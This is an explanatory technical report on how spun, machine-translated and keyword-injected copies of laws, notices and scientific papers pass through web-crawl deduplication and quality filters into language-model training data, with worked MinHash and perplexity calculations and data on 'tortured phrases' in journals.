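# How Machine-Altered Copies of Authoritative Texts Affect What Language Models Learn

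## What altered copies are and how they enter training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text on the public web. Some of that text is authoritative, meaning that an issuer fixes its correct wording or facts, as a parliament does for a law, a patent office for a patent, a health agency for a notice, or a journal for a published paper. Copies of these texts circulate far beyond the issuer's site, and programs have changed some of them along the way. These are altered copies, whether or not the facts in them changed too. A program may have swapped words for supposed synonyms, translated the text, or inserted stray words.

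Model builders collect billions of web pages, including altered copies as well as originals, and a model may learn from both. Nobody appears to have traced a single altered official document from the web to a model's answer. Some of the evidence comes from real altered copies and some from controlled stand-ins, and connecting these findings requires inference.

### From web page to training text

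The process starts with a web crawl, in which a program downloads pages in bulk and follows their links to find more. A few large companies run their own crawls. Many other builders start from the free archive of Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. This is a partial and unrepresentative sample of the web. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), the crawl favours domains that many other sites link to, and Common Crawl deliberately does little curation so that researchers can study whatever they like, including hate speech. Builders therefore train on filtered versions.

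A raw web page is mostly code, menus and notices, so an extraction program has to find the main text. Common Crawl offers its own plain-text version, but in *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) judged that it kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, and used the raw pages instead.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives numbers for each of the later steps. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They used simple rules to remove pages that came from known spam or adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, or contained common spam phrases. They then used a language detector to remove pages that were not in English, which left about 38.8 billion documents.

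The next step was deduplication. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-duplicates, which share most but not all of their wording, left 9.8 billion. From each group of near-duplicates, the Olmo team kept the document with the latest crawl date, while Penedo and colleagues kept one at random. Neither rule favors the issuer's version, so an altered copy can replace the original if the matching software treats the two as near-duplicates.

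A quality classifier then scored each surviving page by its resemblance to examples of good text. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers in each, and chose how much of each group to use by training many very small models on different mixtures and comparing the results. Web pages made up 76% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, and the rest came from academic PDFs, program code, mathematics and encyclopedias. The team also discarded the lowest-scoring text and repeated the highest-scoring web text up to seven times, so a model would train several times on an altered copy with a high quality score.

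Other builders follow similar steps with different tools. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removes exact duplicates, which cuts 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then removes listed spam and adult domains, which leaves 39.1 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) applied similar steps to crawls up to October 2025 and kept both Chinese and English pages. These steps sort pages by language, form, repetition and resemblance to good text, but none compares a page with the issuer's own version.

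Outsiders can rarely check which version of a law or notice ended up in the training data. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) points out that builders who publish a large corpus usually explain how they made it but don't document its contents. Some companies publish neither the corpus nor an explanation of how they made it.

Training itself is a long exercise in prediction. The model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Take an invented official sentence: "An appeal must be filed within 30 days of the notice." After "within 30", the model spreads its probability over "days", "minutes", "miles" and everything else in its vocabulary. The document has "days", so training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "days" slightly more probable in that context. For a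 text of *n* tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that training drives down is

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "days" had a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms); at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The formula has no term for truth. A false copy of the sentence pulls on the model in exactly the way the official one does.

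### Who makes altered copies, and why

The first kind is the spun copy, in which software has replaced words with supposed synonyms. Spinning developed around search advertising. Marketers believe that a site rises in search results when many other pages link to it, so spammers post articles containing such links on hundreds of sites. Search engines penalise duplicate pages, so spammers use spinning to make each posting look different.

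Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014), in *DSpin*, reverse-engineered The Best Spinner, a $77 program that was the most popular tool of the time. It replaced words using a dictionary of about 750,000 synonyms. For "Home" it might choose "House", "Residence" or "Household", making a new choice for each version of the article. The manual advised replacing at least one word in four, because the usual duplicate checkers compare runs of four or more words and miss a copy if every run has changed. The dictionary groups alternatives by word or phrase, so an alternative may not fit the word's meaning in a given sentence. For example, "appeal" in a legal text could be replaced with a synonym meant for the appeal of a holiday resort.

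Plagiarists use the same software to pass off somebody else's work as new. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) gives an example in which "The cat is eating its food" becomes "The feline is savoring its meal." Little meaning is lost in that sentence, but technical and legal terms have fewer substitutes that preserve their meaning.

The second kind is machine-translated copies, including text translated into another language and back again. Money is again a common motive. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, suspect that people translate low-quality English articles into many languages to earn advertising revenue from each version, though they base this on a limited look at one type of content. Translation can also disguise copying, and Google's spam policies list it alongside "synonymizing" as a way of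 recycling other people's pages.

Plenty of machine translation involves no deceit. A site owner can install a plug-in that translates every page, and Reddit has published AI translations of its discussions. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Softens Its Stance On Automated Translation Using AI*, Google said that its policies do not strictly define such content as spam. A public office that uses a translation plug-in may therefore produce altered copies of its own notices. A pipeline that uses a language detector to keep only English text will drop a Swahili translation of an English law, but it will keep an English translation of a Brazilian notice, or an English text that has been translated into another language and back.

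The third kind, the token-injected copy, has stray words, keywords or characters in otherwise unchanged text. One way to make it is to copy a legitimate page and scatter search terms through it "at calculated positions" (*A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, 2019), so that the page turns up in searches for those terms. Another is to break into the official site. Hackers choose government and university domains because search engines rank them highly, which helps whatever the hackers add rank well too. *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble* (2016) reports more than a thousand promotional pages under ca.gov, the Californian government's domain, that all pointed to one online casino.

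A gambling syndicate hid casino pages in about 20 government websites across 16 African countries, according to Techpoint Africa's *The Indonesian gambling syndicate hiding inside government websites across 16 African countries*, which dates the first discovery to May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gambling Goblin Turns Brazilian Government Sites Into SEO Weapons* describes a similar campaign, active since mid-2025. The links and reputation that attract hackers to a domain probably also bring it into Common Crawl, which favors well-linked sites.

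Two cautions apply to these cases. A casino page that somebody adds to a court's website is not an altered copy of anything; it is a new page at a respectable address. Google's policies separate this "page injection" from "content injection", where the hacker changes pages that already exist, and only content injection puts stray words inside an official text. (The line can blur. The guide web.dev's *Fix the cloaked keywords and links hack* describes gibberish pages that borrow parts of the site's own template.)

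The other caution is that hackers often show different visitors different pages. Nigeria's Federal High Court site looked normal to ordinary readers but showed a casino site to people who arrived from a Google search for gambling. Swiss NCSC's *Week 1* documents a Swiss case in which a page turned into a list of links when the visiting software identified itself as Google. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself as CCBot, and the hacker's rule determines whether it receives the clean page or the altered one.

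### Visible damage and factual damage

The invented appeal sentence shows how differently the three kinds of alteration can turn out.

| Version | Sentence | Does it look wrong? | The deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | An appeal must be filed within 30 days of the notice. | No | Correct |
| Spun | An allure must be filed within 30 days of the notice. | Yes | Period intact, but attached to a nonsense word |
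| Machine-translated | An appeal must be filed 30 days after the notice. | No | False |
| Token-injected | An appeal must be filed casino within 30 days of the notice. | Yes | Correct |

Suppose the notice is dated 1 March. Under the official rule, a person may appeal on any day up to 31 March. Under the translated one, 31 March is the day to appeal, so someone who is ready on the 10th will wait three weeks and risk missing the deadline. The translated sentence is good English and reads like law. The casino sentence is plainly broken, but anyone who relied on it would still file on time. The spun sentence falls between these two. A human reader can probably guess that "allure" was once "appeal", but a search for "appeal" would miss it.

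Visible damage is a defect in the wording that a reader or a program can notice without knowing the subject. Factual damage is a change in what the text asserts, which can be noticed only by someone who knows the original. The table pairs each kind of copy with one sort of damage only as an illustration. A spinner that replaced "within" with "after" would produce the same fluent but false sentence as the translator, and a bad translation can be gibberish. Google's definition of keyword stuffing covers numbers as well as words, and a stray "60" beside the "30" would obscure the deadline more than repeated mentions of casinos would.

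The pipeline's filters check a page's surface features, so they can detect visible damage but not a false translation. They might well discard the casino copy, which has the correct deadline, and keep the translated one.

### What a model can take from a copy

An altered copy in the training data can affect the model in several ways, and researchers test for each differently.

A model trained on an altered copy may reproduce the copy's wording. To test for this, a researcher gives the model the opening of a training document and checks whether it continues the text word for word. A model that completes "An appeal must be filed casino" with "within 30 days of the notice" has probably memorised the copy with the injected word, but it has also stated the right deadline.

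Whether a model gives a false fact as an answer is a separate matter, which can be tested by asking the same thing in several ways, such as "How long do I have to appeal?", "When is my appeal due?" and "May I file on the tenth day?" If the model's most probable answers all imply that one must wait until day 30, it believes the false rule. A model's belief here means the answer that it makes most probable and gives across different wordings of a question, with no claim about inner conviction. The different wordings are essential because a model might finish one familiar sentence in the translator's words and still answer every direct question correctly. It might also give the false answer without being able to recite any copy that contains it.

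The last possible effect is that the model learns less about subjects unrelated to appeals. A model has a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable values that store what it learns, and its builders train it on a limited number of tokens. The copies may use up room or training time needed for other facts. A model trained on them could give the correct appeal deadline every time and recite none of the altered sentences, yet still do worse on questions about other subjects. To detect such a loss, a researcher has to test both this model and one trained without the copies on unrelated facts, such as the opening hours of a different office or the fee for a different form.

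## How deduplication treats an altered copy

Deduplication largely determines whether a model trains on an official text, an altered copy of it, or both. The usual methods compare wording, so a changed deadline in a law counts the same as any other changed word. If a program changed only a few words of a long law, the two versions normally match and only one stays in the corpus, but if it changed many words, both stay.

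Current practice goes back to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which examined four datasets. One was C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence still appeared more than 60,000 times. Models trained on more thoroughly deduplicated data produced memorised text ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Developers deduplicate for these benefits, not to find the correct version of a text.

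### Exact copies and repeated passages

Exact matching is the method that takes the least computation. A program runs each document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. Identical texts get the same number, but changing one letter almost certainly changes the number. The program keeps one document for each number and deletes the rest.

Exact matching keeps an altered copy alongside the original but removes most of the faithful copies, so altered text makes up a larger share of what remains. If 100 pages carry the appeal rule word for word and five carry different spun versions, spun text makes up about 5% of these pages before exact matching. Afterwards, one faithful page and five spun pages remain, so the share rises to 83%.

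The shift depends on the errors being random, meaning that they differ from copy to copy. A consistent error follows one rule, so it recurs in the same form. If five sites use the same translation plug-in and get the same wrong sentence, their pages may be identical, and exact matching reduces them to one as well.

In practice, two sites that carry the same law usually have different menus and footers. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) built the open corpus RedPajama-V2, described in *RedPajama*. They looked for exact copies in Common Crawl's plain-text files before any further cleaning, so a different menu was enough to prevent a match.

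Lee and colleagues also built a tool that finds repeated passages inside documents. It joins the whole corpus into one string and lists every ending of that string in alphabetical order, a structure known as a suffix array. For the word "banana", the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The repeated stretch "ana" begins two neighbouring entries, so the program can find repetitions by reading down the list once. When two documents shared 50 or more tokens in a row, the tool cut the passage from one of them. This affected 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

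The tool would cut nothing from a copy with a stray word after every 20 words, because no run of 50 tokens stays intact. But if a copy of a long law differs only in a sentence that states a deadline, the tool can cut the unchanged passages from one version and leave little more than that sentence, with either the true deadline or the false one.

*Olmo 3* describes a variant that partly deals with such leftovers. The variant looks for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English. If two of them enclose other text, and repeated passages cover at least 80% of the whole span, it removes the span. This would remove a stray casino word, but it would also delete the correct deadline if the span came from the official page.

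### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Most builders use MinHash, a technique from 1997, to compare whole documents. *FOLD* (2026), a paper on faster deduplication, still describes MinHash as the state of the art.

The program first cuts each document into overlapping sequences of words. The official appeal sentence has 11 words and so contains seven five-word sequences, from "An appeal must be filed" to "30 days of the notice". In the spun version, "allure" changes the first two sequences and leaves the other five alone. Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two such sets, A and B:

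J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The two versions here share five sequences out of nine, so changing one word in eleven lowers J from 1 to 5/9, or about 0.56.

Nobody can compute J for every pair in a corpus of billions, so the program estimates it. It applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest number. The hash function assigns numbers as if at random, so each of the nine sequences across the two documents is equally likely to get the smallest. The two documents have the same minimum only if it came from one of the five shared sequences, and the chance of that is 5/9, which equals J. The program repeats this with many hash functions, giving each document a short list of minimums called a signature.

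Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long. The program therefore splits each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and looks only for documents that agree on a complete band. All *r* numbers in one band agree with probability J^r. The probability that every band fails to agree is (1 − J^r)^b, so the probability of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

Penedo and colleagues deduplicated their corpus, FineWeb, using five-word sequences and 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. With these settings, two documents have a 56% chance of matching if their similarity is 0.70, 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.80 and 98.8% at 0.85. They accepted this gradual cut-off to save computation. Lee and colleagues had used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20, which gives a much sharper cut-off. They then checked each matching pair by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other.

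### How many changed words a match tolerates

Suppose a spinner replaces a share *p* of the words at random. A five-word sequence survives only if all five of its words do, which has probability s = (1 − p)^5. If each version contains *n* sequences, the two share *sn* of them and together contain 2n − sn, so J = s/(2 − s). The table applies this formula to FineWeb's settings and to those Weber and colleagues used to test RedPajama-V2 (13-word sequences in 9 bands of 13). The figures are calculated, not measured on real spun pages.

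| Words replaced | J, five-word sequences | Chance of a match, FineWeb settings | J, 13-word sequences | Chance of a match, RedPajama-V2 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | over 99.9% | 0.78 | 31% |
| 2% | 0.82 | 97% | 0.62 | 2% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 30% | 0.35 | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.42 | 1% | 0.15 | practically none |
| 25% | 0.13 | under 0.01% | 0.01 | practically none |

With FineWeb's settings, a match goes from nearly certain to unlikely as the share of replaced words rises from 2% to 5%. The Best Spinner's manual advised replacing one word in four, far more than either method would catch. Spun copies rarely match one another either. If a spinner makes two versions of a law and independently replaces 5% of the words in each, their similarity is only 0.43 and they match about 1.5% of the time. Deduplication would keep nearly all of a hundred such versions.

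Inserted words have a similar effect. If a copy has one stray word after every 20 words of the original, it has 21 five-word sequences for every 20 in the original, and 16 of the copy's 21 contain no stray word. That gives J = 16/(20 + 21 − 16) = 0.64, and with FineWeb's settings the chance of a match is about one in three. With 13-word sequences, only 8 contain no stray word, J falls to 0.24, and a match is practically impossible.

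A translation into another language shares almost no word sequences with the original except the occasional name or number. When English text is translated into German and back, whether it still matches the original depends on how formulaic the writing is. Under FineWeb's settings, about 81% of its five-word sequences would need to be unchanged for it to have a 50% chance of matching.

If a program changes one word in a 1,000-word notice and reverses the meaning of the deadline, the Jaccard similarity (J) between the copy and the original is 0.99, and deduplication will almost certainly match them. It then keeps only one of the two, which may be the altered copy. This kind of copy is the most likely to mislead a reader, because it is fluent and wrong in only one place.

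Lee and colleagues found real pages that differed in this way. Two pages in C4 carried the same flight advertisement except for the countries, dates, airports and number of flights per week. Both may have been accurate. If two towns published notices from one template with different appeal deadlines, the software could match those too and remove one town's deadline from the data. About 3% of the documents in C4 and nearly 14% of those in RealNews had near-duplicates of this general kind.

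Differences in page length make matches rarer than the formula suggests. If added commentary makes a page twice as long as the law it faithfully copies, the page's similarity to the original is at most about 0.5, which gives it only a 5% chance of matching under FineWeb's settings.

Builders also often split the corpus into parts and deduplicate each separately, so the software never compares documents in different parts. The Olmo team used 32 parts of roughly equal size. If documents are assigned to parts at random, an original and its altered copy land in the same one about 3% of the time. *DataComp-LM* (2024) examined a web corpus that had been deduplicated with MinHash in 16 parts. Running MinHash again over the whole corpus would have removed 45% of its documents.

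### Matching by meaning

Some builders compare documents by meaning as well as wording. They use an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a model for manufacturing text, used one such method, SemDeDup, after running MinHash. SemDeDup grouped the documents into clusters by embedding and, within each cluster, deleted any document closer to another than a set distance. Together, the two methods removed about 80% of the collection.

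Deduplication by embedding could catch a heavily spun copy, and perhaps a translation if the encoder is multilingual, but it would not separate true copies from false ones. "Within 30 days of the notice" and "30 days after the notice" cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so their embeddings are probably close, and the program would delete one of the two documents regardless of the difference in meaning.

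FineWeb, RedPajama-V2 and Olmo 3's web text were all deduplicated by matching wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such matching can miss in a real corpus. They looked for semantic duplicates of test questions, meaning training examples that set the same task in different words, set a more general version of it, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They computed embeddings for a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each question, they retrieved the closest examples and used another language model to identify the true duplicates.

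Every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published cleaning methods on the pairs they had confirmed, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. MinHash with a threshold of 0.8, combined with a test for shared 13-word runs, removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and none of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

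These duplicates are programming problems, and people may have written many of them independently, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how many altered laws are in the corpus. They do confirm the arithmetic above on real data, since methods that compare wording rarely detect texts that share content but not phrasing.

This study gives less clear evidence on whether a model learns the specific content of a reworded text. Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 extra training on copies of half of the MBPP problems and tested it on both halves. Exact copies raised its accuracy by 16.6 points on the half it had seen and by 2.4 points on the other half. Reworded copies raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points. Most of the gain from rewording therefore came from getting better at this type of problem, and little came from learning the particular problems in the training set. An appeal deadline is a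 particular fact, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would learn it from a reworded copy.

### Which copy survives

After grouping near-duplicates, FineWeb keeps one document from each group at random. If A and B each match C, all three go into one group, even if A and B don't match each other. A copy that differs a good deal from the official text can therefore still replace it if an intermediate version links them.

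When deduplication keeps one page at random from a group of ten, the official page has a one in ten chance of being kept. Losing it is harmless if the other nine differ only in their footers, but it matters if one of them has the wrong deadline and is the one kept.

The Olmo team kept an arbitrary document from each set of exact copies, but kept the most recently crawled document from each set of near-duplicates. The crawl date is when the crawler fetched the page, which can be years after it was written. This may help when a parliament amends a law, because pages fetched later are more likely to have the new text. But if the crawler visited the parliament's site in November and a spammer's copy in December, the team's rule keeps the spammer's copy.

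For RedPajama-V2, Weber and colleagues started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, marking any document whose exact text they had already seen. This again leaves the most recently crawled copy unmarked. For near-duplicates, they published the MinHash signatures and let users of the corpus decide how to handle them.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web pages, keeps the longest document in each group of near-duplicates. This rule favors token-injected copies, which are longer than the originals. SomaliWeb compares documents by their three-word sequences and treats them as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.80. A copy with a stray word after every 40 words has a similarity of about 0.88 to the clean page, so SomaliWeb would keep the copy and discard the clean page.

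*Fine PT-PT Web* (September 2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, goes back to choosing a copy at random by default. Its software can also keep every duplicate and label the groups, so that users can apply a different rule. None of these rules depends on who issued the text. Builders already use each page's web address to block spam sites, and they could also use it to choose the official version, as a later section discusses.

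### When a copy count adds weight

Deleting copies also discards the information that a text had many of them, and Penedo and colleagues found that this can matter. They first deduplicated all their crawls together, starting with the newest, which removed about 90% of the text in a crawl from 2013. They then trained one model on the remaining text from that crawl and another on the removed text, which they had deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting.

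This fits the invented example of 100 faithful pages and five spun ones, in which deduplication left mostly the spun ones, but it isn't direct evidence because Penedo and colleagues did not count altered copies. Many good pages were also missing from the 2013 remainder because a newer crawl contained them too. In response, Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each crawl separately, which lets a text that stays online reappear once per crawl.

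The Olmo team acknowledged that a high copy count is a weak sign of quality, but discarded the counts and used quality scores to choose which documents to repeat. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, keeps the count and uses it to decide how often the surviving document appears in training. It also describes an earlier scheme by other researchers, in which a document with 2 to 5 copies appears three times, one with 6 to 100 copies appears five times, one with 101 to 1,000 appears eight times, and one with more than 1,000 appears ten times.

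The FineWeb2 team thought this gave too much weight to the most copied pages. They checked how often their quality filters rejected documents from groups of each size. In French and most other languages they examined, the filters rejected an above-average share of both text with no copies and text with a great many. The team therefore gave a weight of ten to the group size with the lowest rejection rate, one to every size with an above-average rate, and intermediate weights to the rest. *Fine PT-PT Web* also gives larger groups more weight, but caps the weight for very large groups, which are often spam or boilerplate.

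More builders may adopt such schemes because they seem to produce better models. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), keeping a varying number of copies of repeated passages gave an average benchmark score of about 52.9, compared with 52.1 for keeping just one. The gain is modest, and the benchmarks test subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, so they would not show whether a model had learned the wrong appeal deadline.

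Weighting a page by its number of copies can help or harm an official text. Suppose that 40 pages carry nearly identical copies of a law and five others carry heavily spun versions. Ordinary deduplication keeps one of the 40 and all five spun pages. Under the earlier scheme that FineWeb2 describes, the official page would appear five times and each spun page once. The official wording would then make up half of the pages, compared with one in six after ordinary deduplication and 40 in 45 originally.

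But suppose that one of the 40 pages says "30 days after the notice", and the random draw picks that page. The model would then train on the false deadline five times, because of the 39 other pages that had the deadline right. The chance of this is only 1 in 40 for any one law. Over thousands of laws, random draws roughly preserve the proportion of true to false versions, but every repetition for a given law has the same deadline, whether correct or false.

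## Synonym-swapped scientific papers and quality filters

Deduplication leaves most heavily spun copies in the corpus, so quality filters have to remove them. Spun scientific papers are a good test of how well filters can do this, because researchers have catalogued thousands of them and know which standard terms the odd phrases replaced.

### How spinning breaks technical terms

Spinbot, a website dating from about 2011, rewrites up to 10,000 characters at a time for free. Like The Best Spinner, it makes new choices on each run. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) entered the proverb "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" in *Tortured phrases*. One run returned "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals", and another used "hellfire" instead of "damnation".

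A reader can still work out the proverb from its parts. Technical terms are harder to recover because their meaning belongs to the whole phrase, and the software replaces one word at a time. "Artificial" can mean "counterfeit", and "intelligence" is loosely related to "consciousness", but "counterfeit consciousness" is not a name for artificial intelligence. "Deep neural network" becomes "profound neural organization", and "random forest", a method that combines many decision trees, becomes "arbitrary timberland".

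Synonym swapping garbles medical terms in the same way. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* describes a paper on coronary arteries that used "cardiovascular breakdown" for "heart failure" and "dreariness" for "morbidity". The paper also recommended "treatment of weakness", which may have been "anemia" in the source. The last phrase is the most troublesome because it reads as ordinary English and a reader can't be sure what it replaced.

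Rewriting can also change what an abbreviation stands for. Cabanac and colleagues found a logistics paper containing rewritten abstracts of other people's work. One original abstract discussed convolutional neural networks (CNN) and natural language processing (NLP), which became "Cable News Network (CNN)" and "Neuro-Linguistic Programming (NLP)" in the rewritten version. The researchers note that the tool may have been a translator rather than a spinner.

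Synonym-swapping often preserves numbers. Another abstract in the same paper gave a program's accuracy at classifying Turkish tweets as five percentages, one for each of four topics and one overall, and all five reappeared unchanged in badly garbled sentences. But an article on heart valves, which had taken its text from a description of a water-leak detector, changed a quantity. In the original, a leak lowers the probe's resistance below "a few hundred kilohms", while the copy gives "less than one hundred" and then "several kilo-ohms". Spun papers therefore contain mostly visible damage, along with some factual errors.

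### Detecting tortured phrases

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov named these substitutes "tortured phrases". They noticed the first ones by chance, worked out the standard terms they had replaced, and then searched for known phrases to find papers containing new ones. In May 2021 they searched Dimensions, a database of scientific literature, for 30 such phrases. Elsevier's journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. The researchers estimated that the journal had accepted about 500 questionable articles.

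They could reproduce the phrases by feeding the standard terms to Spinbot, which is good evidence of where many of them came from. Cabanac has since tried to get the same phrases from large language models and failed, according to Retraction Watch. (Not every strange phrase comes from a spinner. "Vegetative electron microscopy", the subject of the next section, has a different origin.)

The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that launched in 2021, automates the search. According to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025), the site searches 130 million papers every week for known phrases that its operators call fingerprints. Some fingerprints require two expressions in the same paper, so "bosom" counts only if "breast" also appears. Others allow extra words within the phrase. The list had 6,545 entries in February 2025 and more than 8,000 a year later.

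A single matching phrase proves little. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* shows 19,626 papers that contain both "malignant growth" and "cancer", and many of their authors were surely just varying their wording. The website therefore lists a paper only if it has at least five tortured phrases, or one that is unmistakable, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". According to the Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, last updated in June 2026, 3% of the papers with any match meet this standard.

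The most recent total, from Clausse, Badalova and colleagues' *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025), is 18,582 papers with tortured phrases, or roughly one in 7,000 of those screened. Journals had retracted about 2,900 of them. Using a looser rule of at least two phrases, CNRS News, a magazine of the French national research agency, gives earlier yearly figures of 416 papers for 2018, 638 for 2019, 1,135 for 2020 and more than 1,500 for 2021. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing withdrew nearly 100 conference papers, including one about "savvy lattices" (smart grids).

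These totals are probably too low, since the screener can find only phrases that someone has already reported. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tortured phrases in two of the 101 papers it sampled, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.2% to 7% in that field. The screener had flagged only nine others among the 7,375 papers in the initial search. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the screener with a version that publishers can run themselves. Of the first 200 results they checked, the two were both right on 100, and the rest were false alarms or misses.

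Many publishers now check manuscripts against the fingerprints. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and others as users, but none of the large AI companies. Model builders use filters that work differently.

### Rules on length, symbols and repetition

The simplest filters count features of the text. C4 keeps only lines that have at least five words and end in a punctuation mark. It drops pages that have fewer than three sentences or contain placeholder text, curly brackets (a sign of program code) or any word from a list of obscene terms. DeepMind's rules for Gopher, a language model from 2021, require a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of three to ten characters, and at least two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". They also limit repetition. For instance, the most frequent pair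 of words may make up at most 20% of a page's characters.

A spun paper would almost certainly pass quality filters, because spinning leaves the sentence structure and the most common words unchanged, and varied synonyms reduce repetition. A fluent mistranslation would pass as easily as a correct translation.

Whether an injected notice passes depends on how the hacker arranges the keywords. Suppose a 1,000-word notice averages five letters a word, and a hacker inserts "online casino" after every 20 words. The 50 insertions add 600 letters to the original 5,000, so the phrase makes up about 11% of the letters, well under Gopher's limit. It would have to appear about once every ten words to break the rule. If the hacker instead adds a block of links on separate lines without punctuation, C4's rule deletes those lines and leaves the official text intact.

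### Perplexity under a reference model

CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers published in 2019, scores pages with a small language model built from Wikipedia text. The score is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the page. It follows from the training loss L given earlier, for a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = e^(L/n)

If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200. CCNet sorts the pages in each language into three equal groups by perplexity, and developers can then train a language model on the group most like Wikipedia.

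The table gives an invented example. The official text has 1,000 words, each counted as one token, and a perplexity of 200.

| Version | Assumed change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Official | None | 200 |
| Machine-translated | One wrong word, ten times less probable than the right one | 200.5 |
| Token-injected | A stray word after every 20, each with a probability of one in a million | 300 |
| Spun | One word in four replaced, each 100 times less probable than the original | 632 |

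The real gaps for the injected and spun versions would probably be wider, because an unexpected word also makes the words after it harder to predict. Filtering by perplexity is therefore the method most likely to remove a spun paper. It is unlikely to catch the false deadline, which changes the score by about a quarter of one percent. If the wrong word were more common than the right one, the false version would even score better.

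*Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* tests a similar method on real spun text, using a language model's predictions to find phrases that don't fit. It caught 87% of the tortured phrases, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were legitimate. The method scores phrases, not whole pages, so these figures don't carry over directly to CCNet. They do suggest that unusual wording is a fairly good sign of spinning but a poor basis for deleting text automatically.

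### Trained classifiers

Most recent pipelines use a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. DataComp-LM uses fastText, a program that represents words and short word sequences as lists of numbers, averages those lists over the page and turns the average into a score. Changing "within" to "after" in a 1,000-word notice affects only a few items in that average, so the score hardly changes.

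The choice of good examples matters much more. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), DataComp-LM took its good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for AI assistants, and from the highest-voted answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language. The bad examples were random web pages.

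A quality filter that favors text resembling Reddit answers would probably give low scores to both a synonym-swapped paper and its original, because journal articles don't read much like Reddit answers. A formal legal notice would probably also score low, with or without casino keywords. A mistranslated page that asks "How long do I have to appeal?" and gives a clear, friendly and false answer would probably score high.

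FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected using a score for educational value from 0 to 5. Penedo and colleagues used a large language model, Llama 3, to rate sample pages and then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. The instructions award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but not for accuracy. Even pages that include advertisements can earn the first point, so a few injected keywords would not necessarily ruin a page's score. A spun paper's scientific topic would raise its score, while its muddled prose would lower it. The smaller model also processes only 512 tokens at once, so if a dataset builder scores a paper in a single pass, the score reflects roughly the first page and is unaffected by spun passages after it.

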